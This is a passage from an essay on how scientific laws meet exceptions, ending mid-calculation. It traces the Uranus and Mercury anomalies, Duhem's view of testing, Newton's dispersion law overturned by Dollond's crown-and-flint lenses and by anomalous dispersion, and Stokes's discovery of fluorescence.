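The size of a deviation can be a clue to its cause. Chemists could predict the density of a vapour from the weights of its atoms, but phosphorus and arsenic gave vapours twice as dense as predicted, and mercury and cadmium gave vapours half as dense. Jevons left these anomalies unclassified. He would not call them limiting exceptions, because the exact ratios suggested that the law still held in some modified way, and he was right. The predictions assumed two atoms per molecule, whereas phosphorus and arsenic vapours have four and mercury and cadmium vapours have one.

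### Whether laws of nature can have exceptions

Jevons insists that there are "no such things as real exceptions to real laws". George Gore, an English electrochemist of the same period, agrees that exceptions contradict only our imperfect statements of laws. Both men accept that some textbook laws have exceptions. Jevons says that "All liquids expand by heat" is an erroneous statement for anyone who knows that water below 4 °C contracts when heated.

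No observation could count against this doctrine. If a physicist found an exception to the best-supported law in science, Jevons and Gore would reply that the statement had never been a law, and they could say the same about any other exception. They use "law" to mean a statement true of every member of some class, so the doctrine is true by definition and gives no information about how regular nature is. Jevons seems not to have considered the absence of exceptions a discovery about the world, since he predicts in his preface that rigorous logical scrutiny will show the "Reign of Law" to be "an unverified hypothesis".

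Like Hume in his sixth rule, Gore held that some difference must lie behind an exceptional result, and he added that a wider law must cover both the exception and the ordinary cases. Water near 4 °C fits this claim, but radioactive decay may not. Two radium atoms may be alike in every respect that physicists can describe, yet one may decay today and the other in a thousand years. On the usual reading of quantum theory, nothing about the atoms accounts for the difference in timing, and the law gives only the probability of decay. Looking for a difference is still good advice, because there often is one, but the search is not guaranteed to succeed.

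### Hot and cold platinum

Gore's own research shows how late an exception can turn up. He put hot and cold platinum in various liquids and noted the direction of the electric current between them. Where he had excluded chemical action and other interference, the hot platinum was negative to the cold in acid liquids and positive in alkaline ones. After a large number of cases, he concluded that the chemical nature of the liquid determined the direction of the current. He then tried more liquids and found a few clear exceptions, among them selenious acid and chrome alum. He gave up the law and concluded instead that the direction depended on the liquid's molecular structure.

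The exceptions refuted the first law, but the wider law that replaced it is less useful than it looks. With the first law, anyone who had test paper could have predicted the direction of the current in a new liquid. To make the same prediction with the wider law, someone must first work out which structures give which direction and how to recognise those structures without measuring the current.

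Gore thought that a sufficiently exhaustive search would in many cases almost certainly find an exception. The rarer the exceptions, the longer the search must be. Suppose that one liquid in fifty breaks a law and an investigator picks liquids at random. The probability that n tests all miss the exceptions is 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.36 after 50 tests and 0.05 after 150. If the investigator tests only common liquids and the exceptions are all rare ones, no number of tests will find them. Gore advised chemists to work more often with rare substances, though mainly because these may show an effect more strongly.

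When investigators have several exceptions, they can group similar ones and compare them with the ordinary cases. What the exceptions share may point to a wider law. With only one or two exceptions, they have to eliminate rival explanations instead.

### Uranus and Mercury

Many important anomalies are residual phenomena, the small remainders left after investigators subtract the effects of all known causes. A chemist who starts with 100 grams of material and recovers 95 still has 5 to account for. Gore valued small remainders above large ones because they lead towards causes more remote from common observation. But a remainder also contains the errors in everything the investigator subtracted, so it is not always clear whether explaining it requires a new cause, a new law or a better calculation.

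Two similar discrepancies in astronomy had opposite outcomes. In the 1840s Uranus, then the outermost known planet, was straying slightly from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity and the pull of the other planets. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each attributed the discrepancy to an unknown planet. Astronomy's *March 11, 1811* (2026) recounts that Le Verrier published a predicted position in June 1846 and, when French astronomers showed little interest, sent it to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. On 23 September, the day the letter arrived, Galle found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place. Newton's law stood, because the discrepancy came from a planet missing from the calculations.

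Mercury's perihelion, the point in its elongated orbit nearest the sun, slowly moves around the sun. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the other planets should move it by 527 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Observations showed that it moved 38 arcseconds more than this. Simon Newcomb corrected the excess to 43 arcseconds in 1882. At that rate, the excess takes over four thousand years to add up to the width of the full moon.

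Astronomers welcomed the anomaly, according to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, because it could lead to a discovery. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. According to Sheehan and Misch (2016), in *A special centennial*, he at first doubted that it could be a single planet, because one heavy enough to cause the anomaly would be so bright that somebody should have noticed it during an eclipse. He preferred a ring of small bodies. Le Verrier changed his mind when Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, reported a spot moving across the sun, and named the planet Vulcan.

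Observers at the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869 did not see Vulcan. In 1878 James Craig Watson and Lewis Swift each reported strange objects near the eclipsed sun, but their positions disagreed, and a rival astronomer, Christian Peters, argued persuasively that Watson had seen two known stars. In 1908 cameras from the Lick Observatory recorded 300 stars around the eclipsed sun, all of them known.

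In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r²⁺ᵟ instead of 1/r², with δ = 0.00000016. In a nearly round orbit, this moves the perihelion by about πδ radians, or 0.104 arcseconds, in each revolution. Mercury goes round the sun about 415 times a century, which gives the 43 arcseconds that Newton's law left unexplained. But the moon goes round the earth about 1,337 times a century, so the same change would turn its orbit by an extra 139 arcseconds, which astronomers could not reconcile with the moon's motion. Hugo von Seeliger kept Newton's law and explained Mercury's extra motion by clouds of small particles around the sun, an explanation that satisfied Newcomb.

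Albert Einstein solved the problem in November 1915 with his general theory of relativity, which gave 43 arcseconds a century without any quantity adjusted to fit Mercury. The theory also predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 1.7 arcseconds, and British expeditions confirmed the bending at the eclipse of 1919. Newton's law itself was wrong, but the error was too small to notice in most of the solar system.

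In 1859 nobody could have known that Mercury's case would end differently from that of Uranus. Each planet departed slightly from its calculated path, and an unseen body of the right mass in the right place would have explained either departure. After the recent discovery of Neptune, another hidden body seemed likely. Earlier, Alexis Clairaut had used a fuller calculation to explain a motion of the moon's orbit that Newton could not reconcile with his own law. While Mercury's excess motion was still unexplained, Jevons wrote that investigation had so often explained such discrepancies that physicists now regarded them as merely apparent. That expectation was itself an inductive generalisation, and Mercury was a real exception to it.

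Uranus and Mercury were the outermost and innermost planets known, so each was at an edge of the evidence for Newton's law. Relativity adds 43 arcseconds a century to the precession of Mercury's orbit, 8.6 to that of Venus and 3.8 to that of the earth, so the law fails more noticeably towards the sun. But in 1859 astronomers had no reason to expect it to fail at the inner edge rather than the outer one.

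### What a failed prediction leaves open

The French physicist Pierre Duhem traced this difficulty to the logic of testing. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argues that a physicist never derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone. Let H be the hypothesis under test, A₁ to Aₙ the other assumptions, and O the predicted observation. The test then has this form:

1. If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O.
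2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

When a prediction fails, logic alone does not show whether the hypothesis or one of the other assumptions is false. The predicted orbits of Uranus and Mercury relied on Newton's law and on a list of the bodies pulling on each planet, which was assumed to be complete. Uranus departed from its predicted orbit because the list was incomplete, but Mercury did so because the law was wrong. For OPERA, the false assumptions concerned the delay in a fibre and the rate of a clock.

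Duhem's main example comes from optics. Franz Neumann held that the vibrations in polarised light are parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener arranged two beams that should have produced alternating dark and bright bands if Neumann was right, but no such bands appeared. However, Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could keep Neumann's hypothesis if they used potential energy as the measure instead.

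Jevons thought that one fact clearly irreconcilable with a theory was enough to overthrow it, giving Newton's theory of light particles as an example. That theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem, more careful than Jevons, argued that this result showed Newton's system of assumptions was wrong as a whole but left open the idea that light consists of particles, on which physicists could have built another system. Physicists did bring back particles of light in the twentieth century, though of a very different kind.

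Duhem's argument allows some premises to be more doubtful than others. He accepts that a physicist may blame one hypothesis, but says this conclusion is only as reliable as the physicist's confidence in all the others. Sometimes the physicist can test those others separately. Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to use symptoms in the whole body to infer where an illness lies, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel.

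The comparison with a doctor fits Mercury better than it fits OPERA. OPERA's physicists could time the fibre by itself, much as a watchmaker takes out a wheel. They relied on other instruments, as Duhem would have pointed out, but muons in the neighbouring detector showed the same delay. Astronomers studying Mercury could not remove the sun. They could only change one premise on paper, work out what else would follow, and then look for a planet in the telescope, an extra turn in the moon's orbit or a shift in the apparent positions of stars around an eclipsed sun.

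## How laws of refrangibility failed in untested materials

Newton's law of gravity failed at the near end of a range of distances, whereas two early laws about coloured light failed in new materials, such as lead glass and purple dye. The experiments behind the two laws had varied the angles and shapes of the prisms considerably but had hardly varied the material.

Refrangibility is Newton's word for how strongly a ray bends when it passes from one transparent material into another. The modern measure is the refractive index. If a ray in air makes an angle i with the perpendicular to the surface, and an angle r once it is inside the material, the material's index is:

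n = sin i / sin r

By the law of sines, the ratio of the sine of the angle of incidence to the sine of the angle of refraction is the same at every angle for a given colour and material. The ratio differs slightly between colours, and this difference is called the material's dispersion. Newton's figures for his glass were 77/50, or 1.54, for the extreme red and 78/50, or 1.56, for the extreme violet. A prism of this glass therefore bends violet more than red and spreads white light into a spectrum. A lens of this glass focuses violet closer to the lens than red, which puts coloured fringes round the image.

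### Newton's law of dispersion

Newton's early reputation rested on a paper of 1672. In it, as Fara (2015) explains in *Newton shows the light*, he linked a ray's refrangibility to its colour and argued that colour belongs to the light itself. To compare the spread of colours between materials, he described in *Opticks* how he put a glass prism inside a prism-shaped vessel of water, so that the water and the glass bent the light in opposite directions. He reported that the light stayed white whenever it came out parallel to its original path, and that colours gradually appeared at its edges whenever it came out at an angle.

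From this he inferred a law for light passing between air and any denser medium:

(n for violet − 1) / (n for red − 1) = the same number in every medium

Newton's glass gave a ratio of 0.56/0.54, or 28/27. He then used this ratio to calculate the indices of rainwater instead of measuring each colour. Starting from 4/3 for red, he got 109/81 for violet, a spread of about 0.012. Modern measurements give about 0.013, so the law worked well for the second material he applied it to.

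If the law were true of every medium, nobody could make a lens free of colour fringes. A second lens that cancelled the colours of the first would also cancel all its bending, so the pair could not focus light. Newton called the improvement of refracting telescopes "desperate", meaning hopeless. David Brewster, in *Memoirs of the Life, Writings, and Discoveries of Sir Isaac Newton*, blames Newton's words for holding back the subject for a long time.

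The historian of science William Whewell recounts that an experimenter named Lucas, at Liège, repeated Newton's prism experiment but could never get a spectrum more than three and a half times as long as it was broad. Newton insisted that the experiment, done properly, would give a ratio of five. Whewell thinks it very probable that Lucas's glass dispersed light less than Newton's. If so, Newton dismissed a real exception as an error. According to Brewster, neither man asked what the other's prism was made of.

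### An objection from geometry

The mathematician Leonhard Euler made the first open challenge in 1747. He believed that the human eye forms images without colour fringes, and concluded that a suitable combination of materials could do the same. He proposed a different law, in which the logarithms of the indices are proportional, and used it to design a lens of glass and water. His premise was false, since the eye does spread colours, though too little for us to notice. John Dollond, a silk-weaver turned optician in London, replied that Newton had long ago proved such a lens impossible. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Achromatic Glasses* (1860) notes that Dollond failed to foresee that one could be made.

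In 1754 the Swedish mathematician Samuel Klingenstierna found a fault in Newton's reasoning by geometry alone. In a simplified version of his argument, light passes from air into a wedge of angle A and index n, and from there into a second material of index m. A ray that meets the first face at angle i, and continues inside at angle r, ends up parallel to its original path only if:

sin i = n sin r  and  n sin(r + A) = m sin(i + A)

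When the angles are small, their sines are nearly proportional to the angles themselves, and the two conditions combine into one:

(n − 1)A = (m − 1)(i + A)

A and i are the same for every colour, so if all the colours come out parallel, n − 1 must be a fixed multiple of m − 1, which is Newton's law. At larger angles, the exact conditions require a different relation between n and m for each wedge. But Newton had set no limit on the angle. If his result held for every wedge, the indices of water and glass would have to depend on the shape of the glass.

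Klingenstierna concluded that Newton had made some mistake. But he conceded that the law was nearly right at small angles, and he still doubted that any combination of lenses could remove the colour. His argument showed that Newton's report could not be true in every case, but it did not show how two real materials compare, and he recommended new experiments.

### Dollond's prisms

Dollond did the experiments himself in 1757, and the Royal Society heard the results the next year in his paper *An Account of Some Experiments concerning the Different Refrangibility of Light*, which had a covering letter from the telescope maker James Short. Dollond repeated Newton's test with a glass prism of about 60° in a wedge-shaped vessel of water, and adjusted the vessel until an object seen through both looked neither raised nor lowered. By Newton's law the object should have kept its natural colour,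 but it had coloured fringes as strong as those from a single glass wedge of nearly 30°. Dollond judged that the glass spread the colours almost twice as much as the water did.

Dollond then tried a plate glass wedge of slightly less than 9° and again found strong colour when the refractions of the water and glass were equal. Newton's law had therefore failed at a small angle, where Klingenstierna's objection had not applied. When Dollond widened the water wedge, the colours disappeared although the light was still bent. The ratio of the water's refraction to the glass's was then five to four, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica.

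Later that year he compared different kinds of glass. Wedges of crown glass (the ordinary window glass of the time) and flint glass (which contains lead) dispersed light very differently. Their colours cancelled when the crown wedge bent the light three units one way for every two that the flint wedge bent it the other.

A lens maker can work out from such figures how strong each part of a colour-free lens must be. The standard measure of a glass is now its Abbe number:

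V = (n for yellow − 1) / (n for blue − n for red)

A glass with a high Abbe number spreads colours little for a given amount of bending. A modern crown glass has an Abbe number of about 64.2 and a modern flint about 36.4. Under Newton's law, the ratio of n − 1 between any two colours is the same in every material, so the two glasses would have equal Abbe numbers.

The power φ of a thin lens is 1 divided by its focal length. It equals (n − 1)K, where K depends only on the curvature of the surfaces. Between red and blue light the power therefore changes by (n for blue − n for red)K, which is φ/V. Two thin lenses in contact, one of each glass, have a combined power of 1 and no difference between red and blue if:

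φ₁ + φ₂ = 1

φ₁/64.2 + φ₂/36.4 = 0

The solution is φ₁ = 64.2/(64.2 − 36.4) = +2.31 for the crown and φ₂ = −36.4/(64.2 − 36.4) = −1.31 for the flint. For a combined focal length of one metre, the convex crown lens needs a focal length of about 43 centimetres and the concave flint lens about 76 centimetres. If both glasses had the same Abbe number, the second equation would reduce to φ₁ + φ₂ = 0, which contradicts the first. Newton correctly deduced from his law that a colour-free lens was impossible, but the law was false because crown and flint have different Abbe numbers.

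The same calculation with Dollond's ratios shows why his first lenses disappointed him.

| Materials | Ratio of bending at which colours cancel | Convex lens | Concave lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and plate glass (Dollond) | 5 to 4 | +5 | −4 |
| Crown and flint (Dollond) | 3 to 2 | +3 | −2 |
| Modern crown and flint | 64.2 to 36.4 | +2.31 | −1.31 |

Water and glass differ so little in dispersion that the water lens must be five times as strong as the finished lens. Strong lenses need deeply curved surfaces, which blur the image even in light of one colour. Short and Dollond report that the water lenses gave images free of colour but far from sharp. Crown and flint glass needed gentler curves, and Dollond chose them so that the blur from one lens cancelled the blur from the other. Chester Moor Hall, a gentleman in Essex, had made such lenses by about 1733 but published nothing.

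### Why Newton saw white light

John Dollond could not say why he and Newton had got opposite results from the same experiment. Brewster suspected the water, in which Newton sometimes dissolved sugar of lead to make it bend light more strongly. This would also have raised the water's dispersion to match that of the glass. Dollond's son Peter thought the difference might lie in the glass. The best optical glass in Newton's England came from Venice, and Newton's figure for the density of common glass, 2.58 times that of water, is consistent with Venetian glass. The English flint in John Dollond's prism was at least 3.22 times as dense as water. Peter cut a prism from an old plate that he took to be Venetian and got very nearly the result Newton had reported.

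An experiment supports Peter's explanation, and modern figures make it plausible. John Dollond found Venetian glass to be much like crown glass. For the same bending, water (Abbe number about 56) spreads colours only about 15 per cent more than modern crown glass, whereas modern flint glass spreads them about 54 per cent more than water. On either explanation, Newton happened to compare two materials with similar dispersions, so more trials with the same prism, at however many angles, would have kept confirming his law.

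Euler at first disbelieved Dollond's result because it seemed so contrary to accepted principles. He accepted it after the mathematician Alexis Clairaut vouched for the experiments and Zeiher, an experimenter in St Petersburg, traced the effect to lead in the glass. Zeiher varied the lead content, which had been almost constant in Newton's evidence. The more lead he added, the more the glass spread the colours, while the average bending changed little.

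After these results, Newton's proportion held only within a single material. For thin prisms of one kind of glass, twice the bending still gives twice the spread of colour, which Dollond never disputed. The rule that no lens can be free of colour also narrowed to thin lenses of one material in contact. Contact matters because the power of two lenses a distance d apart is φ₁ + φ₂ − dφ₁φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are their individual powers. If both are of the same glass, a change of colour alters φ₁ and φ₂ in the same proportion, and the total stays constant when d is half the sum of the two focal lengths. The eighteenth-century mathematician Roger Boscovich pointed out that such a pair makes an eyepiece without coloured fringes.

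### Herschel and the order of the colours

Dollond's crown and flint lenses did not cancel the colours completely. Brewster describes a faint border of green and purple round bright objects in even the best telescopes of this kind. In *On Light*, written in the 1860s, John Herschel explains that refractive index does not vary with colour in the same proportions in every material, so two spectra of the same total length can have their colours spaced differently. In flint glass, he notes, the green lies nearer the red end of the spectrum, while in hydrochloric acid it lies nearer the violet. A pair of lenses that brings red and blue together will therefore usually leave green slightly out of place.

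Herschel begins with Newton's finding that an isolated ray in one material keeps its colour and obeys the law of sines through further refractions. This suggested to Newton an invariable connection between colour and refrangibility. Herschel warns that "The propositions in question cannot be generalized", because a given colour has a different index in each medium. The law of sines does generalise, and Herschel extends it to invisible rays beyond the violet and the red, each with its own index.

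In the same passage as his warning, Herschel himself generalises that each medium spreads the colours by its own law, "though always in the same order of succession", from red, which bends least, to violet, which bends most. This held for every prism in ordinary use, but there was already an exception.

In 1862 the French physicist François-Pierre Le Roux filled a hollow prism with iodine vapour, which absorbs the middle of the spectrum and lets red and blue through. He found that the vapour bent red more than blue, and called this anomalous dispersion. In 1870 Christian Christiansen, in Copenhagen, found that an alcoholic solution of fuchsine, a purplish-red dye that strongly absorbs green, also bent violet less than red. August Kundt then found the effect in a series of dyes and noticed that each strongly absorbed some band of colours. The refractive index rose as the colour approached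 the band from the red side and was unusually low just beyond it, on the violet side.

Experimenters had missed this partly because they made their prisms from clear materials. A substance that absorbs visible light strongly makes a very bad prism, so they had excluded the cases in which the order changes.

### Resonance

The order reverses because the charges inside a molecule can oscillate, and they respond most strongly to light at their own natural frequency, f₀. Light near that frequency gives up energy to them, which produces the absorption band. On either side of the band, the charges oscillate in response to the passing wave and send out waves of their own, which combine with it and change the speed at which its crests advance. For a thin vapour with one such resonance, the contribution to the index is approximately:

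n − 1 = C / (f₀² − f²)

Here f is the frequency of the light and C is a positive constant. The formula leaves out friction, so it does not apply inside the band.

The contribution is positive below f₀, where the charges move in step with the wave's push, and negative above it, where they lag half a cycle behind, as a swing does when someone pushes it back and forth too fast. Suppose the band is in the green, with red at 0.8 of its frequency and blue at 1.2. In units of C/f₀², the contribution is 1/(1 − 0.64), or +2.8, for red and 1/(1 − 1.44), or −2.3, for blue. Other resonances, far off in the ultraviolet, add nearly the same amount to both, so red still has the higher index and bends more.

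In clear glass the important resonances are in the ultraviolet, above every visible frequency. From red to violet, f gets closer to f₀, the denominator shrinks and the index rises, so violet is refracted most, as is familiar. The lead in flint glass brings strong absorption closer to the visible range, so its index rises more steeply towards the violet than that of crown glass. Whewell had written that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained how the differences in dispersion bore on the theory of light. Resonance explains both those differences and the reversed order in iodine and fuchsine.

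The second law must then be narrowed to say that violet bends more than red in any material that has no absorption band between them. Materials can't simply be divided into normal and anomalous ones, because the same material can behave both ways at different frequencies. Fuchsine keeps the usual order among colours on the same side of its absorption band, and the refractive index of ordinary glass falls with rising frequency inside its absorption bands in the ultraviolet.

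## How fluorescence limited the law that a ray keeps its refrangibility

Dollond's prisms and Kundt's dyes did not contradict another of Newton's laws. Under this law, once a prism has separated a ray of one colour from the rest, nothing changes the ray's colour or refrangibility. A green ray bends by different amounts in water and in flint glass, but when it returns to the air it is still the same green, and a given prism bends it exactly as much as before. Physicists would now say that the ray keeps its frequency, the number of vibrations it makes each second.

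### Newton's tests and his proviso

In his 1672 paper *New Theory about Light and Colors*, Newton wrote that a ray's colour and refrangibility are not changed by refraction, by reflection from natural bodies, "nor by any other cause, that I could yet observe". He had sent separated colours through further prisms and through coloured materials. He had also reflected them from bodies that had other colours in daylight, and from the thin film of air between two glass plates. The light grew brighter or fainter, but its colour never changed.

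The proviso limits the claim to the cases Newton had examined. In *The First Book of Opticks. Part II* (1704), Newton names fewer possible causes of change but leaves the proviso out of the law, stating that the colour "cannot be changed by reflexions and refractions". After describing the experiments, he adds that he has never yet found a body that noticeably changes the colour of light of a single colour by reflecting it. The bodies he had tried in such light included paper, ashes, gold, grass, peacock's feathers and an infusion of *lignum nephriticum*, a Mexican wood.

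At least two of these break the law. The wood infusion glows blue under violet or ultraviolet light, and the green colouring matter of grass gives out a faint red light under violet or blue. Newton knew that the infusion looked different colours from different sides, and in 1672 he explained this by saying that some substances reflect one sort of light and let another through. That is true of gold leaf, which he mentioned in the same sentence, but it does not explain the infusion's blue.

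### Herschel's surface and Brewster's beam

*On a Case of Superficial Colour* (Herschel, 1845) begins with a green fluor spar from Alston Moor in northern England, which mineralogists knew for its blue surface. Herschel had found something similar in a solution of quinine sulphate. The solution is as clear as water when looked through, but from some angles it shows a sky-blue colour, which comes almost entirely from a thin layer next to the surface where the light enters. Light that had crossed this layer seemed no weaker and no different in colour, yet it could not produce the blue again in a second vessel of the same solution. In a supplement that spring, *On the Epipolic Dispersion of Light*, Herschel named the effect after the Greek word for a surface. He called light that had lost the power to produce it "epipolized", but did not explain how such light differed from any other.

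David Brewster, who had been studying similar effects since the 1830s, disagreed that the surface mattered. He concentrated sunlight with a lens and saw a blue beam running deep into the quinine solution. He concluded that this was internal dispersion, his name for an effect he had already found in fluor spar and in an alcoholic extract of green leaves. Herschel found no sign that the blue light was polarised (vibrating in a single direction), but Brewster found that a considerable part of his beam was.

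George Gabriel Stokes, the Cambridge mathematician and physicist, repeated Brewster's and Herschel's observations. In *On the Change of Refrangibility of Light* (1852), he reports that he could see the thin layer and the long beam together if he moved the vessel so that the lens did not focus just inside the surface. He traced the polarised light to specks of dust in the liquid, which reflected the sunlight. So Brewster had classified the effect correctly, and Herschel was right that something odd happened at the surface. Neither had explained why light that had crossed a fraction of an inch of the liquid could no longer produce a blue glow, though it was otherwise unchanged as far as anyone could tell.

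### What Stokes ruled out

In the wave theory, a kind of light is defined by its polarisation and its period of vibration, which determines its refrangibility. Stokes reasoned that the light must have changed in one or the other. He at first took Newton's law as an axiom, so blue light could come only from blue light already in the beam, and the change had to be in polarisation.

Stokes imagined the liquid treated the two kinds of circularly polarised light differently. In such light the direction of vibration turns like a corkscrew, either right-handed or left-handed. If the liquid scattered right-handed blue light strongly and let left-handed blue light through, the scattered light would become an equal mixture of both kinds. Half of it would escape, and the liquid would scatter the rest again. But the light that had crossed the layer would have lost much of its blue, and a prism showed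 no dark bands in that part of the spectrum. Stokes would have needed further assumptions to explain their absence, and he dropped the idea.

Stokes also mentioned in a footnote that other physicists had suggested a third possibility, that two rays of the same refrangibility might differ in the form of their vibration, as a violin and a flute differ on the same note. He set this aside because he was convinced that light of one refrangibility is all of one kind, but he did not give his grounds. His argument by elimination therefore depended on that conviction as well as on the wave theory, much as Duhem would have expected.

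The remaining explanation was a change of refrangibility. Stokes thought this less improbable than a fault in the wave theory, and it explained the observations very simply. Invisible rays beyond the violet enter the liquid and produce visible blue light. The liquid is nearly opaque to these rays, so they produce most of the blue near the surface. Light that has crossed the layer looks unaltered because it has lost only invisible rays. The hypothesis also explained why the blue layer was easy to see in weak daylight but hardly visible in strong candlelight, since candles emit few of these rays.

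### The tube in the dark

Stokes first tested this with coloured glasses. A pale smoke-coloured glass stopped the glow when he put it between the window and the tube of quinine solution. When he held the same glass in front of his eye instead, he could still see most of the glow. To see why this matters, suppose that light of frequency f arrives with strength I(f), that the glass passes a fraction T(f) of it, and that the liquid sends a fraction S(f) towards the eye. If nothing changes the frequency, the light that reaches the eye is:

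I(f) × T(f) × S(f)

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the glass should have the same effect on either side of the tube. Its effect was very different on the two sides, which means the light entering the tube and the light leaving it differed in frequency.

Stokes found this conclusive but expected that some readers would not. He therefore passed sunlight through a slit and three prisms to make a spectrum, placed the tube just outside the red end, and moved it slowly through the colours. For nearly the whole visible spectrum, the light went through the solution as it would have through water. Close to the violet end, "a ghost-like gleam of pale blue light" shot across the tube. The glow strengthened as he moved the tube on, then faded, but continued far into the region where a screen showed nothing. By then it had shrunk to a very thin layer at the surface, where Herschel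 had seen it.

A second experiment used only visible light. Stokes isolated a narrow strip of indigo light and let it fall partly on an extract of green leaves and partly on white paper stuck to the vessel. He saw one vertical bar, red on the liquid and indigo on the paper. When he looked at the bar through another prism, the indigo half shifted much further than the red half. The red light was therefore less refrangible than the indigo light that had produced it, by the same kind of test Newton had used to establish the law.

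Herschel wrote a referee's report for the Royal Society on Stokes's paper, which proposed discarding the term "epipolized". The following year Stokes, in *On the Change of Refrangibility of Light.—No. II*, adopted "fluorescence" as the general name, partly because using it did not commit anyone to a theory.

Herschel and the French physicist Edmond Becquerel had come close earlier. In *On Light as a Means of Investigation*, his Aberdeen lectures of 1884, Stokes recalls that Herschel had once thrown a spectrum on turmeric paper and seen it continue in yellow beyond the violet. Herschel put this down to the way the paper reflected light, and wondered whether the colours began again past the violet. Becquerel had seen sulphides glow only while certain rays were falling on them. He had also shown by photography that a quinine solution was opaque to rays beyond the violet, but he did not connect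 the two observations.

Fluorescence soon became a way of studying invisible rays. In *On the Long Spectrum of Electric Light* (1862), Stokes describes replacing his glass prisms with quartz, which lets through rays that glass absorbs. Using fluorescent materials to reveal those rays, he found that the spectrum of an electric discharge was six or eight times as long as its visible part.

### Why Newton did not see it

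The infusion Newton tested does not glow in red or green light, and in violet light it glows blue, a colour close to violet. His separated colours were also slightly mixed. He knew this, and wrote in the *Opticks* that if refraction altered a colour too little for the eye to notice, the change "ought to be accounted none at all". With impure light, a faint trace of another colour could easily be attributed to the impurity. Stokes avoided this problem by working beyond the violet, where any visible light from the tube was much harder to explain that way.

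The Soviet physicist Sergey Vavilov, introducing his Russian translation of two of Newton's papers in 1927, wrote that Newton's means of separating colours was too imperfect for him to notice fluorescence, and that this saved the principle that a ray keeps its refrangibility. Vavilov thought that such imperfections had helped science more than once, and that the discovery of fluorescence in the seventeenth century would have thrown optics into confusion.

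He may well be right about the confusion. When Newton published, most people believed that prisms and coloured bodies make colours by modifying white light. An infusion that turned violet into blue would have looked like proof of that, and Newton could not have explained it. Chance protected a useful law in this case, but it also misled Newton when he happened to use a prism and a vessel of water with similar dispersions and concluded that nobody could make a colour-free lens.

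### A changed ray or a new one?

Newton traced every colour either to a source that gives out some kinds of light in excess or to something that later removes certain kinds from the mixture. In 1884 Stokes said that fluorescence "forms no exception to this rule" if we regard the fluorescent body as a secondary source of light. He was defending a rule about the origin of colour, but treating the body as a source also protects the law about refrangibility, because no ray has changed if the indigo ray ends in the leaf extract and a red ray begins there.

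Philosophers can call this redescription, which means keeping a law by classing the exception as something the law never covered. Whether it saves Newton's law depends on which of two versions is meant. The first holds that a ray keeps its refrangibility for as long as it exists. Fluorescence does not contradict this if the original ray has ceased to exist. The second is about what an observer will see, and holds that if light of one refrangibility falls on a body, only light of that refrangibility will come back.

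Stokes had already devised a test that refutes the second version, whatever the light is called. It uses two filters, each opaque to everything the other lets through. One covers a window, and an observer looking through the other at objects in the room should see nothing. In practice, Stokes could make the room dark enough that he could not read ink writing on a white porcelain tablet. When he put a piece of uranium glass between the filters, it shone brightly enough to make the writing legible.

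Newton's own evidence came from lighting bodies with one colour and observing the light they sent back. Stokes's redescription of fluorescence keeps the law about rays but restricts the prediction drawn from it, that a body lit with one colour sends back only that colour. The prediction now holds only for bodies that do not fluoresce under the light in question.

This reclassification, like that of vanadium, needed evidence besides the exception itself, and Stokes had some. The blue light leaving the quinine solution was unpolarised even when the incoming light was polarised. Light of a single refrangibility produced a mixture of colours, and in uranium glass the mixture was almost the same whichever rays excited it. These results are what one would expect if the substances were emitting their own light rather than reflecting the incoming light.

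The best test is to cut off the incoming light and see whether the glow continues. In 1853 Stokes would not call fluorescence a kind of phosphorescence, because nobody had traced a gradual transition between them. Becquerel then built a phosphoroscope, an instrument for viewing a body very soon after the light on it is cut off. He found that some solids described as fluorescent went on shining briefly in the dark. By 1884 Stokes had no doubt that the two effects were of the same nature, although nobody had yet detected a delay in a liquid. Later instruments detected one. The glow of quinine sulphate in dilute acid lasts about 20 nanoseconds, long enough for light with a wavelength of 350 nanometres to vibrate some 17 million times.

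The law about rays still needs a restriction of its own, as shown by a subject on Stokes's list for the 1884 lectures, the effect of a body's motion on the refrangibility of the light it reflects. A mirror moving at speed v towards a source raises the frequency of the reflected light by a fraction of about 2v/c, where c is the speed of light. At 30 metres a second this is two parts in ten million, far too little for Newton to have detected with a prism. The evidence that supported the redescription of fluorescence is missing here, because the light does not remain in the mirror and leaves in a definite direction, with its polarisation related to that of the incoming ray. It is therefore better to say that reflection preserves frequency when the mirror is at rest than to call the mirror a secondary source as well.

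### Stokes's rule

Stokes told his Aberdeen audience that observation showed that fluorescence changes the refrangibility of light "always in the direction of a lowering". This became known as Stokes's rule. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had suggested the phrase "degraded light" to him.

Like the law it partly replaced, the rule was least secure near the limits of the evidence. In the quinine solution, the invisible rays and the blue light are far apart in frequency. But in an extract of the dye archil, Stokes had found in 1852 that the red glow began when the exciting light was also red, with the same refrangibility "or nearly so". Where the two are so close, some of the emitted light might be more refrangible than the exciting light, contrary to the rule, and an observer judging by eye could easily miss it.

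In the 1870s, the German physicist Eugen Lommel excited a red naphthalene dye with light from the lower-frequency part of its absorption band and reported that some of the light it gave out had a higher frequency than the light going in. Other physicists repeated the work and disputed the result for decades. Impure light could create a false exception, because a little stray blue in the exciting beam would produce high-frequency fluorescence in the ordinary way. Better measurements eventually supported Lommel.

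Albert Einstein gave the rule a theoretical basis in 1905, in his paper proposing that light carries its energy in separate packets, now called photons. His argument runs as follows:

1. Light of frequency f consists of photons, each with energy hf, where h is Planck's constant.
2. The substance absorbs one photon of frequency f₁, and this photon alone supplies the energy for an emitted photon of frequency f₂.
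3. The substance is not itself a lasting source of energy.
4. Therefore hf₂ cannot exceed hf₁, and f₂ cannot exceed f₁.

A photon's energy can also be calculated from its wavelength λ, as hc/λ, where hc is about 1,240 electronvolt-nanometres. Quinine sulphate absorbs well at 350 nanometres and emits most strongly near 450. The energies are:

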